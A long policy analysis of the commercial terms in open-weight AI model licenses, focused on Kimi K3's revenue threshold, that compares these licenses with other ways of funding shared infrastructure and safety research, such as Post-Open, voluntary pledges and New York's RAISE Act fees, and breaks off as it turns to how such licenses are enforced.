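Meta's license for Llama 2, released in July 2023, set the pattern for these licenses by requiring any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license, which Meta could refuse. Meta counted users only in the month before the release, so companies that passed the threshold later were exempt. Alibaba set a threshold of 100 million users for its first Qwen model that year, then moved many of its models to the Apache 2.0 license to attract developers.

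Moonshot started with milder terms, releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added paragraph, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. The paragraph required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently on its interface. The company behind the product did not have to pay or get permission.

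In December 2025 Mistral set a much stricter limit for Devstral 2, a model for writing code. A company has no rights under the license if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. The limit also applies to employees of such a company and to modified versions of the model, whoever supplies them. Mistral released a smaller version under Apache 2.0 at the same time.

The Chinese developer MiniMax went further in April 2026 and required written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, whatever the user's size. It relaxed the terms two months later for its next model, M3, and some users thanked it for listening to complaints.

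Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. K2's license had set a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue from one product. K3's main threshold is the same amount, but it covers a whole group of companies' revenue over twelve months, or about $1.7 million a month on average. A hosting business that exceeds it must now have Moonshot's agreement.

### The Kimi K3 clause

The license on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, alter, sell and fine-tune the model free of charge, provided that they keep the notices and obey the law. It also sets a four-part condition for large hosts.

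The clause applies to a company if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business. This means giving others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition covers a typical host that sells API access. It excludes finished products that use a model only within particular features, such as a travel app that summarizes hotel reviews, and services that only relay requests to models that others host, as OpenRouter does.

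The revenue condition is met if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million, from all sources, over any twelve consecutive months. Because affiliates are included, a host can't stay below the threshold by splitting itself into several small companies. On a literal reading, a company that once crossed the threshold still meets the condition even if its revenue later falls.

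A company that meets both tests must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or anything derived from it, "for any commercial purpose". This requirement also covers uses other than hosting. A large cloud company that hosts only other developers' models would still need an agreement to put K3 into its own note-taking app, even though the app alone would not count as a hosting business. The license sets no price and does not oblige Moonshot to offer an agreement.

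The license exempts internal use, which it defines as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its abilities available to anyone outside. It also exempts any use of K3 through Moonshot's own products or through hosts that Moonshot has certified.

K3's license also keeps the display rule from K2's, with the same thresholds for a single product and the same exemptions.

### Three companies and one threshold

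A hosting startup with revenue of $19 million a year falls below the threshold and owes Moonshot nothing, even if all of that revenue comes from selling access to K3. If a company with revenue of $2 million bought it, the group's revenue would be $21 million and the startup would need an agreement with Moonshot.

Suppose a cloud company with $40 billion in revenue wants to offer K3 to a first customer, who will spend $100. The company already sells access to other models, so it must sign an agreement before it takes the $100. It may test K3 on its own servers before signing, since that is internal use.

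Suppose a bank with $50 billion in revenue runs K3 on its own machines to help employees compare contracts. It needs no agreement, regardless of how much money K3 saves it, because it has no hosting business and uses the model internally. If the bank later put K3 into a customer app, the exemption for internal use would no longer apply, because the app's outputs would reach outsiders. The bank would still need no agreement, because it doesn't sell access to models. It would have to display the name "Kimi K3" only if the app had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

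The startup earns $19 million from K3 and pays nothing, while the cloud company needs permission to earn $100. The test depends on a company's line of business and total size, as Huxiu also observes, and not on its income from the model. This is crude, but total revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, whereas income from one model is hard to isolate and can easily be disputed.

That simple rule creates a sudden jump in fees at the threshold. Suppose Moonshot asked for 30% of all K3 sales from any host above the threshold, the highest share it has reportedly sought. A startup whose sales grew from $20 million to $21 million would then pay $6.3 million and keep $14.7 million. Its sales would have to reach about $28.6 million before it kept $20 million again. Moonshot could avoid this by charging small hosts less, or by charging only on sales above the threshold, but the license doesn't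 commit it to either. Huxiu compares the new licenses to that of the game engine Unreal, whose owner takes a share of a game's revenue once that revenue passes a threshold. Unreal's test is closer to what its customers gain from the engine.

The number of hosts below K3's threshold varies by country. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Huxiu concludes that in China the new revenue tests affect only large platforms, such as those of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu.

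### How other licenses treat the same companies

Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 under terms similar to K3's. The revenue threshold is higher, at $50 million, and again includes affiliates. The license also covers a second type of business, which Alibaba calls an "AI Work Assistant". The term mainly covers coding and office productivity products, and Alibaba gives its own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. It excludes specialized products such as translation tools and shopping apps. A large company that sells no access to the model itself can therefore still need Alibaba's permission if its product competes with Alibaba's.

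Later that month Alibaba dropped the revenue test for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of its next generation, so a company of any size in either line of business needs permission before using that model commercially. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B stayed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba thus gives away the model that brings in developers and restricts commercial use of the models that large companies are more likely to sell.

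The MiniMax M3 license is the main exception to the practice of applying thresholds to a whole company. Its threshold of $20 million a year counts only revenue from the relevant product or service. Commercial users below the threshold must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once, while those above it need written authorization. This approach comes closer to charging for what a company earns from the model, but a cloud company could dispute whether the relevant service is its M3 offering or its entire model platform. Some developers complained that the license still did not make clear what counts as commercial use.

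Applied to the three companies above, the licenses give these results:

| License | Startup with $19 million, all from selling access | Cloud company with $40 billion, first customer for the model | Bank with $50 billion, internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Free | Separate agreement | Free |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Free | Separate agreement | Free |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Permission | Permission | Free |
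| MiniMax M3 | Label and notice | Label and notice, if the new offering counts as its own service | Depends on what counts as commercial use |
| Devstral 2 | Free | No rights under the license | No rights under the license |
| GLM-5.3 | Free | Security review | Free |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Free | Free | Free |

Of these developers, only Mistral clearly excludes the bank. This makes sense for a company that wants to sell its coding model directly to large businesses. The Chinese licenses do not restrict those businesses and focus on companies that could take the developer's customers.

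DeepSeek kept the plain MIT license for V4-Pro and sought income from its own hosted service instead of license fees. On August 13, 2026, it published new weights for the model and raised the service's peak price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Customers of the service pay for computing power, speed and reliability, which the downloadable weights don't provide. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believed that other hosts could not match its costs. Huxiu questions whether that still holds, since DeepSeek's higher price gives other hosts more room to undercut it.

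Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu, had also made money without putting a charge in its licenses. In 2025, almost three quarters of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. It raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400%. Z.AI kept the MIT license for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash but wrote a new one for its flagship, GLM-5.3. The new license requires a security review rather than a payment from hosting businesses whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over twelve months.

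Competition from permissively licensed models limits what other developers can charge. Tencent and StepFun released recent models under Apache 2.0, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. In April 2025, Willison noted that competition was making Llama's license a liability, because users choosing between similar models could reject one over even a mild restriction. The history of Qwen and of Z.AI's models fits this. Both companies began with restrictions, dropped them to gain users, and brought some back for their strongest models once those models were harder to replace.

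### Talks over a share of the revenue

K3's license sets no price, so companies must negotiate one with Moonshot. In August 2026 Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model and sought up to 30% of the revenue from related services, according to three people interviewed by Reuters (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, The Jerusalem Post). A deal would be the first large one of its kind between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud company. The 30% was an opening position, and crossing the $20 million threshold does not by itself commit a host to any percentage.

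The two sides also had to decide what the percentage would apply to. If a customer spends $100 on K3 and the host's computing costs are $60, 30% of the sale is $30, while 30% of what remains after those costs is $12. China Newsweek quotes Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, who considers this choice the central issue in the negotiation.

Bundled contracts complicate the calculation further. A large business may sign a yearly contract with Amazon that covers storage, databases and several AI models, with one discount on everything. Wallstreetcn points out that Moonshot's income would then depend on how much of the contract the parties attribute to K3. The calculation is much simpler for a specialized host that sells only tokens.

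Moonshot also wants to verify how many tokens a host has sold, but the parties had not agreed on how to audit this or what data Moonshot would receive. The cloud companies have to protect their customers' information. Monthly token totals reveal little about any one customer's requests, so an independent auditor could probably solve most of this problem, but Moonshot may want more detailed data than it needs for billing.

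Smaller companies have already signed agreements. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced one in July to share revenue from tokens. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot that includes help running the model efficiently and early access to the next one. These hosts are buying a service as well as permission, so they would have a reason to keep paying for a while even if a cheaper rival appeared.

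When K3's weights came out, Willison counted seven hosts selling the model through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Companies with different costs would normally charge different prices to run a model that anyone can download. Wallstreetcn takes the similar prices as a sign of close cooperation with Moonshot, but found no evidence that Moonshot dictated them.

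Microsoft's customers could use K3 before any direct deal. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported on July 30 that Fireworks, a specialized host, was running it for them. Microsoft labels this a non-Microsoft product on its *FW-Kimi-K3* page and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. By contrast, Microsoft sells and manages the older K2.6 itself, according to its *Kimi-K2.6* page. K3's license may explain the difference, because it exempts use through a certified host, though Microsoft has not given this as its reason.

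K3 ranked third in the world on a common capability index when the talks became public. Offering it may help a cloud company keep customers who also buy storage and security. Moonshot needs the clouds to reach large businesses that have already approved them as suppliers and might hesitate to buy directly from a Chinese startup. But the clouds sell many competing models, and Guo thinks Moonshot will find it very hard to get a 30% share. Wallstreetcn calculates that Moonshot would receive $200 million from $1 billion of K3 sales at a 20% share and $300 million at 30%, unless an equally good model with lower costs and a looser license takes those sales.

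On September 3, China Money Network reported that the talks were continuing while Moonshot prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement or a breakdown since. Politics may have slowed the talks, because the US Treasury Secretary had said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and a contract with Moonshot could create legal risks for an American host. In October, Moonshot introduced a stronger successor to K3, called K3.1 Pro, and promised to release its weights on November 4 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The new model improves Moonshot's bargaining position but could make a deal limited to K3 less valuable to cloud companies.

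### Where the money goes

These clauses tie payment, or the duty to negotiate one, to commercial scale. K3's license does not direct any of the money to safety research, testing or infrastructure that other developers could use, and neither do the reported terms for Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax M3. Moonshot could spend its share on testing the next model, spend it on training or pay it to shareholders. K3's license also disclaims all liability, so a host that pays for an agreement gains no protection against claims unless it negotiates for that too.

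GLM-5.3's license is the only one in the group that uses a company's size to trigger a safety review. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI had delayed releasing the model's weights because of cybersecurity risks. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the review must come before any commercial use, and Z.AI decides its scope and method. Reviewing one very large host could improve safeguards for many users. But companies of that size usually have strong security teams already, while a small host needs no review even if it has no filters or customer checks. Z.AI's discretion also lets it delay a competitor for commercial reasons, and the license provides no money for anyone else to do safety work.

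A separate agreement can contain duties that the public license leaves out. Databricks, which offers Kimi models on its data platform, forbids customers from using the models or their outputs to build competing models. Kimi K3's license has no such ban. MiniMax excluded the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea from the license for its video model H3 because of a copyright lawsuit and unsettled regulation. Organizations there can still apply for permission if they commit to compliance measures. A developer could also require a large host to keep its filters on, report serious incidents or contribute to a safety fund.

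Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding who should contribute money, since it shows who can afford to, but it is a poor guide to who should filter and report. A startup with $19 million in revenue could have more customers probing hospital networks than a large cloud company does.

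## Paying for shared infrastructure, standards and safety research

The fees in the newer model licenses go to the developer that trained the model. AI companies also depend on work that no single developer sells. Registries store and deliver the software these companies build on, specialists write tests that show how models behave, and researchers look for ways to make models safer. Competitors can use the results too, so each company has a reason to let others pay. A license could collect money for this work, but so could an industry fund, a regulator or the tax office.

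### Who pays today

Programmers build much of their software from ready-made packages downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and Maven Central (for Java). AI developers get much of the code that trains and runs their models the same way. Registries handled close to 10 trillion downloads in 2025, according to the Rust Foundation (2026).

Commercial users cause most of this traffic, and few of them pay for it. *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025) reproduces a joint statement from September 2025 in which eight organizations that run or support registries objected to this. A few companies, such as Microsoft and Sonatype, pay for some registries, and nonprofit foundations run others on grants and donations. Demand is growing exponentially at many registries, while sponsorship grows linearly at best. Companies' automated systems often download the same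 files repeatedly instead of keeping a copy, and AI agents add to the load. Some firms also use the registries as a free worldwide delivery network for proprietary products.

The signatories accept that last practice but want heavy users to contribute. They suggest partnerships priced by usage, faster or more reliable service for high-volume customers, and paid extras such as usage statistics. Individuals would keep free access. Sonatype's *From Abuse to Alignment* reports that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the use of Maven Central. A whole company can share one address, so these are not necessarily 1% of users, but the figure suggests that a registry could recover most of its costs by billing relatively few customers.

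Progress since then has been slow. Registry operators formed a working group in May 2026, and the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* called for commercial users to become paying customers. In September, large technology companies committed to supporting the registries (OpenSSF, *Sustainable Package Registries*, 2026). *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the foundation still considered current funding models inadequate because infrastructure and security costs were rising.

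Model files are far larger than software packages. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about 300,000 times the size of a five-megabyte package. Most developers rely on Hugging Face, a private company, to deliver such files.

Developers generally pay to test their own models, as DeepSeek did when it commissioned Concordia AI. Running a test can be cheap. One set of checks that Moonshot designed for hosts takes about 15 hours on 16 processors, which would cost about $480 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. Writing good tests costs much more because specialists have to devise the tasks, check the answers and replace tasks that models have learned to solve.

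AI companies, governments and philanthropists all fund safety research. The companies employ their own researchers and decide what to publish. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The same year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of just over $10 million for outside researchers.

### The free-rider problem

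Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $12 million to write and would be worth $3 million to each of ten firms. The total benefit of $30 million far exceeds the cost, but a firm that paid for the suite alone would lose $9 million. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $1.2 million and has a net gain of $1.8 million.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each (millions) | Net gain to each payer (millions) | Gain to each firm that does not pay (millions) |
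|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | −$9 | $3 |
| 3 | $4 | −$1 | $3 |
| 4 | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| 5 | $2.40 | $0.60 | $3 |
| 10 | $1.20 | $1.80 | None left |

Once others have paid for the suite, a firm always does better by not paying, and economists call a firm that does this a free rider. If all ten firms wait for the others to pay, nobody writes the suite and each firm forgoes $1.8 million. Five public-spirited firms could still fund it and come out slightly ahead, which may be why voluntary schemes exist.

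The firms could sign a contract that takes effect only if all ten join. Refusing would then cost a firm $1.8 million, because there would be no suite to use for free. This can work among ten firms that know one another, although the last to sign could hold out for a discount. It would not work among thousands of companies, but a license can cover that many because everyone who takes the model accepts the same terms.

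The problem also disappears if the suite is worth more to one firm than it costs. If it is worth $15 million to the largest firm, that firm will pay the full $12 million and let the others use the suite for free. However, the firm that pays decides what the suite measures.

### Moonshot's tests for hosts

Moonshot's program for checking how well hosts run its Kimi model is an example of a standard that one company pays for. Customers may blame the model when a host runs it badly, so Moonshot has its own reason to find the fault.

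The program began with tool calls, the structured commands through which a model operates other software. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is whether a tool call has the correct format. Another is how often the host's copy calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's. It combines two proportions:

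F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that match a call by Moonshot's service. Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also makes. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool in 2,000 cases and the host in 1,800, of which 1,500 match. Precision is 83%, recall is 75%, and F1 is about 79%. A perfect score is unrealistic because the model's responses vary at random. Moonshot's own service averaged 76% in repeated tests on the Kimi K2 Thinking model, so Moonshot set the acceptable minimum at 73%.

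In November 2025, Moonshot found that the host Fireworks formatted every K2 Thinking tool call correctly, compared with 86% of calls on Google's cloud and 83% on Chutes. Chutes also made nearly twice as many calls as Moonshot and fell below the minimum for similarity. These differences matter for agents because errors accumulate over a task. If 86% of calls are valid and failures are independent, an agent has only about a one in five chance of making ten calls without an invalid one.

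Moonshot AI widened the program when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six sets of checks, covering the host's settings, reading text in images, interpreting other images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot published all but the programming test. It promised a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers use them. It traced many early complaints to hosts using the wrong settings, which are easy to correct once found.

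Moonshot has a conflict of interest, because it sells access to the same models as the hosts it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* follows its results with a claim that an outside evaluation confirms the superior performance of the company's own service. Publishing the tests reduces the problem, since hosts can dispute a bad score by repeating the test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts the tool-call test for a separate evaluation toolkit. It keeps Moonshot's service as the baseline, which is reasonable for checking whether a host reproduces the official model.

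More money could soon depend on these grades. An exemption in Kimi K3's license makes certification by Moonshot AI valuable to a host, but the license doesn't define the requirements for certification. If Moonshot bases certification on the tests, it will set the standard, grade its competitors and reward those that pass. An independent body could take over the grading and use the same tests.

None of the six checks measures safety. A host could pass them all while running the model without filters or ignoring reports of abuse. The same method would also work for safeguards, since the tester could send harmful requests to each host and count the refusals.

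### When users can switch

Suppose the developer of a popular model charges each of the ten firms $1.2 million under its license and spends the money on the $12 million test suite, which it publishes. Then a rival releases an equally good model under the MIT license. A firm that switches saves $1.2 million and can still use the tests, so its gain rises from $1.8 million to $3 million.

The nine remaining firms pay $10.8 million, which leaves the fund $1.2 million short. The developer can raise the fee to $1.33 million, but that gives the others more reason to leave. Once only three remain, each would have to pay $4 million for something worth $3 million. The fund then collapses, even though every firm was better off when all ten paid.

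Switching costs can delay a firm's move to the rival model. If the move requires $2 million of engineering work, a firm that switches to avoid the annual fee would be worse off after one year but better off by the end of the second. The developer could also restrict the tests to firms that pay, so that a firm that left would lose benefits worth $3 million. That would protect the fund, but firms that didn't pay would go without the tests, which would put the public at greater risk.

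Seldo (2026) argues in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* that licenses that require nothing beat those that require even slightly more. Facebook put its React software under the MIT license in 2017 after a major open source foundation banned the old license from its projects and WordPress said it would drop React. When Elastic restricted Elasticsearch in 2021, Amazon developed a copy from the last open version, and Elastic returned to an open source license in 2024. HashiCorp's restrictions on Terraform also led to a rival copy.

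Seldo's rule is too absolute, since MongoDB kept growing after it restricted its license in 2018. It also applies differently to models. Amazon's engineers could keep improving their copy of Elasticsearch, whereas someone who copies an old set of weights needs an expensive training run to catch up with the developer's next model. A model developer that charges a fee is therefore threatened less by copies of its own work than by rivals that train good models and give them away.

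A fund is safer if it collects money where users cannot easily avoid paying. Seldo proposes that registries charge companies for supplying packages and automatically pass part of the income to the packages' maintainers. A company that switched packages would still pay, as long as both packages came from the registry.

### Post-Open and the one percent

Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, wants to avoid the problem of switching by charging once for a whole collection of software. He calls the project Post-Open and says its license is not open source. Individuals and small businesses would use the collection for free, but companies with more than $5 million in annual revenue would pay, as would smaller ones that sell products containing the software or keep their changes private.

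Post Open's draft *Post-Open Paid Contract* (2024) sets the fee at 1% of a company's entire revenue. Perens later told Slashdot that the rate would rise gradually to a maximum of 1%. That would be better, because under the draft a company that grew slightly past $5 million could suddenly owe $50,000. The fee is based on revenue because accountants can hide profits, as Perens learned in the film industry.

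Each paying company also tells an outside accounting firm which programs it uses and how much. The accountants give Post-Open only the combined totals, so it never sees an individual company's figures. Post-Open then divides the money among the people who wrote the programs, according to how much companies use each program and how much of it each person wrote. This is a good answer to the auditing dispute between Moonshot and the cloud companies, although Perens had not yet decided how to deal with companies that lie about their revenue.

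Post Open's draft operating agreement (2025) caps executives' salaries and lets the organization put at most half of its gross revenue into reserves. Contributors who have written more than 20,000 lines of code or documentation can vote, but board elections begin only after there are 1,000 such members. An appointed board runs the project until then.

The amount a company pays does not depend on how much of the software it uses. A supermarket chain with revenue of $10 billion would owe $100 million even if it ran one program from the collection on one computer. At a profit margin of 2%, that is half its profit. In *Do they even see themselves how utterly ridiculous they are?*, a comment on the news site LWN, excors (2024) quotes Post-Open's own estimate that IBM would owe $60 million a year, but points out that IBM's revenue implies about $600 million. Perens does not expect today's largest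 companies to join. He hopes that small companies will build on the software and start paying as they grow.

The plan depends on a collection good enough to attract those companies, and the project has had trouble paying even for its own design. HamOpen.org, its parent organization, said in the fundraising appeal *Help Create Post Open, The Next Generation After Open Source* that Post-Open had received no grant and had operated for more than a year without funding.

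Post-Open would also need changes before it could pay for AI safety. Its first version would reward only code and documentation, because software can trace who wrote them. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model may write little of either. The scheme also would not pay for code written by AI, and it has no method for dividing the value of a model's weights among the people who gathered the data, designed the training and tested the result.

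### Voluntary funds

The Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry started, asks companies to give $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Companies send the money directly to maintainers or foundations of their choice. Vlad Miricioiu, who works on the pledge, says in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that it has raised $7.2 million in about two years. That equals one year of suggested contributions for only 3,600 developers. Sentry itself gave $1 million in 2026, up from $750,000, according to Miricioiu's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (2026).

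Companies that wanted to give often didn't know whom to pay. Miricioiu found gaps in the records of the software they relied on, partly because programs can contain compiled code that nobody has listed. A central fund can hire people to look for neglected projects. Since 2022, Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, has paid for security staff, development work and audits at package registries.

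Voluntary contributions arrive quickly and need no legislation. But a donor can stop giving after a bad year, and contributing companies subsidize competitors that don't contribute. In safety research, the most useful project may also be one that embarrasses a donor. Companies could reduce the risk of a donor blocking or defunding such work by committing money for several years and letting outsiders choose the projects.

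### Fees that pay for a regulator

New York will soon charge some developers a fee. The final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's similar law has no such fee, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

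The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the fee to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. If a developer fails to pay, the office can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

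The state divides the costs "pro rata" but does not specify by what measure. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and six developers qualify. With equal shares, each would owe $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. If shares were proportional to revenue, the largest company might pay most of the total. The department will probably have to specify the measure in its rules.

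The act's fee is harder to avoid than a license fee, because a developer cannot escape it by changing the model's license and because publishing the weights counts as deployment. But the fee pays only for administering the act, not for public test suites or safety research, and a company that only hosts someone else's model owes nothing.

### Public provision

Governments can also do the shared work themselves. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that publishing weights does little for people who cannot afford to run them. They call for public money to run and adapt models as well as train them, and for publicly accountable institutions to manage the results.

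The economics of open models have been compared to those of a lighthouse. One ship can use the light without leaving less for others, but someone still has to pay for it, and shipowners have traditionally done so through a charge called light dues. Open models have also been compared to a free library that has grown so large that visitors need a paid guide to find a book, so only people who can afford the guide benefit.

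Tan and colleagues describe four existing approaches. Governments can hire private companies, as in India's national AI program, or support networks of universities and civic groups, such as Empire AI in New York. They can also closely control companies, as in China, or offer services directly, as Sweden did with its language model GPT-SW3. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, so taxpayers helped pay for the model that introduced many people to RAIL licenses.

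Critics expect public projects to be slow, wasteful and easy for companies to influence. Tan and colleagues answer that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These successes show that governments can build difficult technology, but not that a typical public AI project would be worth its cost. A public model might also attract few users. In May 2025, one small Llama model had 6 million monthly downloads, while a comparable OLMo model from the nonprofit Ai2 had 29,000. Governments might therefore achieve more by giving researchers access to popular models and funding tests of those models than by training competing ones.

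Companies can free ride on public spending too. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other developers of open models would benefit if governments paid to run those models. Governments could ask for something in return, such as commitments on openness and safety.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommends developing a strategy for access to computing power in the public interest and making continued funding depend on regular reports about a project's results. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, observes that an openly licensed system can still be inaccessible to most people because the data, equipment and expertise are elsewhere.

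### What to charge for

The payment schemes differ in the basis of the charge and in who controls the money:

| Scheme | What sets the amount | Who receives the money | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Open | Up to 1% of revenue, for companies above $5 million | Software contributors | Post-Open's board, under a formula based on use and authorship |
| Open Source Pledge | $2,000 per developer employed, voluntarily | Maintainers and foundations | The company that gives |
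| Seldo's registry charge | A company's supply of packages | Registries and maintainers | The registry |
| RAISE Act | The regulator's costs, divided among large developers | The regulator | New York State |
| Public AI infrastructure | Tax law and public budgets | Public institutions and their contractors | Governments and the institutions they fund |

The basis for dividing costs can shift almost the whole bill from one company to another. Suppose a fund needs $10 million a year from three companies. A developer trains all the models and has $2 billion in revenue and 30 million users. A bank has $48 billion in revenue and a million users. A startup has 69 million users on its free chat app and almost no revenue.

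| Basis of the charge | Developer | Bank | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.4 million | $9.6 million | Almost nothing |
| Training compute | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Users | $3 million | $0.1 million | $6.9 million |

A charge based on revenue makes the bank fund nearly everything, despite its small part in the AI market. A charge based on compute falls on whoever builds the most demanding models. This suits a fund for testing frontier models, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot pass the charge on to people who download them. User numbers are a closer measure of public exposure, but a charge based on them would ruin the startup. They are also hard to verify when people run models privately.

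Combining criteria can avoid the worst results. New York uses both compute and revenue to decide who must pay, which excludes a bank that uses little compute and a startup that has little revenue. Registries could charge by use, because they can count downloads and their costs rise with traffic.

### Contributions in kind

Companies can also contribute information or access, which may be worth more to others than it costs to provide. If a company spends $100,000 discovering that a common safeguard fails, it might spend another $2,000 describing the failure to nine competitors that would otherwise each have to discover it themselves.

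New York will require some contributions of this kind. Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. When large developers release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

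The definition of an incident excludes many events that other developers could learn from. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer need not report a theft that it discovers before anyone is hurt. The state also keeps incident reports confidential. That should make companies more candid, but competitors may learn about a failure only from the anonymized summaries that the office will publish each year from 2028.

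A release license could require more. Lenartowicz's *The AI Commons Licence* proposes standard clauses that companies could add to contracts for AI services. Some would direct money to contributors or maintenance. Others would require incident reports, records of changes, and test summaries that customers can compare across versions. Providers could reserve capacity for public-interest users, and a company could demand the necessary information from its suppliers as well as its customers. Lenartowicz was still looking for projects to try the clauses, so there is no evidence yet that companies would accept them.

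When a model's weights are closed, giving researchers access could be the most valuable contribution, because outsiders cannot otherwise examine the model's internal workings. When the weights are open, the obstacle is more often the cost of computing. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, runs open models on shared equipment and lets researchers study and alter what happens inside them. A large host could offer idle processors for the same purpose.

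A license could let companies provide data or access instead of paying part of a fee. Someone would then have to value each contribution, since companies would prefer to provide whatever is easiest to give up, such as results from tests that every model already passes.

### Should those who gain most pay most?

Perens calls open source the world's largest corporate welfare system. The richest companies get the software free, though they could easily pay for it, while many of the people who write it earn nothing from it. On this view, it is only fair that those who profit most from shared work help maintain it.

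A company that uses software under the MIT license has a good defense against a demand to pay for past use. It can argue that it has broken no promise, since the author offered the work free to everyone and may have gained a reputation, a job or useful corrections in return. The defense is much weaker against a charge for future service, because a registry has to buy storage and respond to security alerts every day, and nobody promised to do so forever.

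Even if those who gain most should pay most, revenue is a poor measure of gain, as the supermarket example shows. Charging registries' customers by use fits the principle far better. For safety research, the principle is a reason not to raise the money through a license. If research prevents an AI system from shutting down a hospital, the patients benefit whether or not they have ever used AI. Charging them a license fee would be absurd, but they already contribute through taxes.

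Taxation can also pay for work that companies would never fund themselves. Suppose a better test suite costs $50 million and is worth $30 million to the ten firms combined and $40 million to the public. The suite is worth more than it costs, but the firms would not willingly pay more than $30 million for it. A government can add the public's share. It can also tax companies whichever model they use, which prevents the switching that destroyed the license fund. Voters can remove the people who decide how to spend the money.

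Perens replies that copyright already gives authors a way to charge, without a new law or tax. A license can also reach users in many countries at once, while a government that taxes its own companies to pay for tests lets foreign competitors use them for free. Tax revenue may also go to roads or debt unless legislators reserve it for AI safety.

These advantages are strongest where a developer has a model that others cannot easily replace and a specific service to fund, such as checking its hosts. They are weak for basic safety research, which has to continue even if the developer loses its lead. Taxes are a better way to fund that research. Regulator fees are better suited to supervising the largest developers, and compulsory insurance pools are perhaps better suited to compensating victims.

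## Whether license conditions can be enforced

Fees and duties in a license change little if people can safely ignore them. To enforce a condition, the developer needs a legal right that courts recognize, a party bound by it, evidence of a breach, and a useful remedy. If any of these is missing, the others help little. For example, even a well-drafted contract is not enough if nobody notices the breach or if the person who violated its terms never agreed to them.

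Developers have rarely tested whether license conditions can be enforced. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use. Stable Diffusion's license forbids harassment, yet many people used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco city attorney did sue companies that had altered open models for this purpose, but under California's law against unfair business practices rather than a license.

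### Copyright in weights

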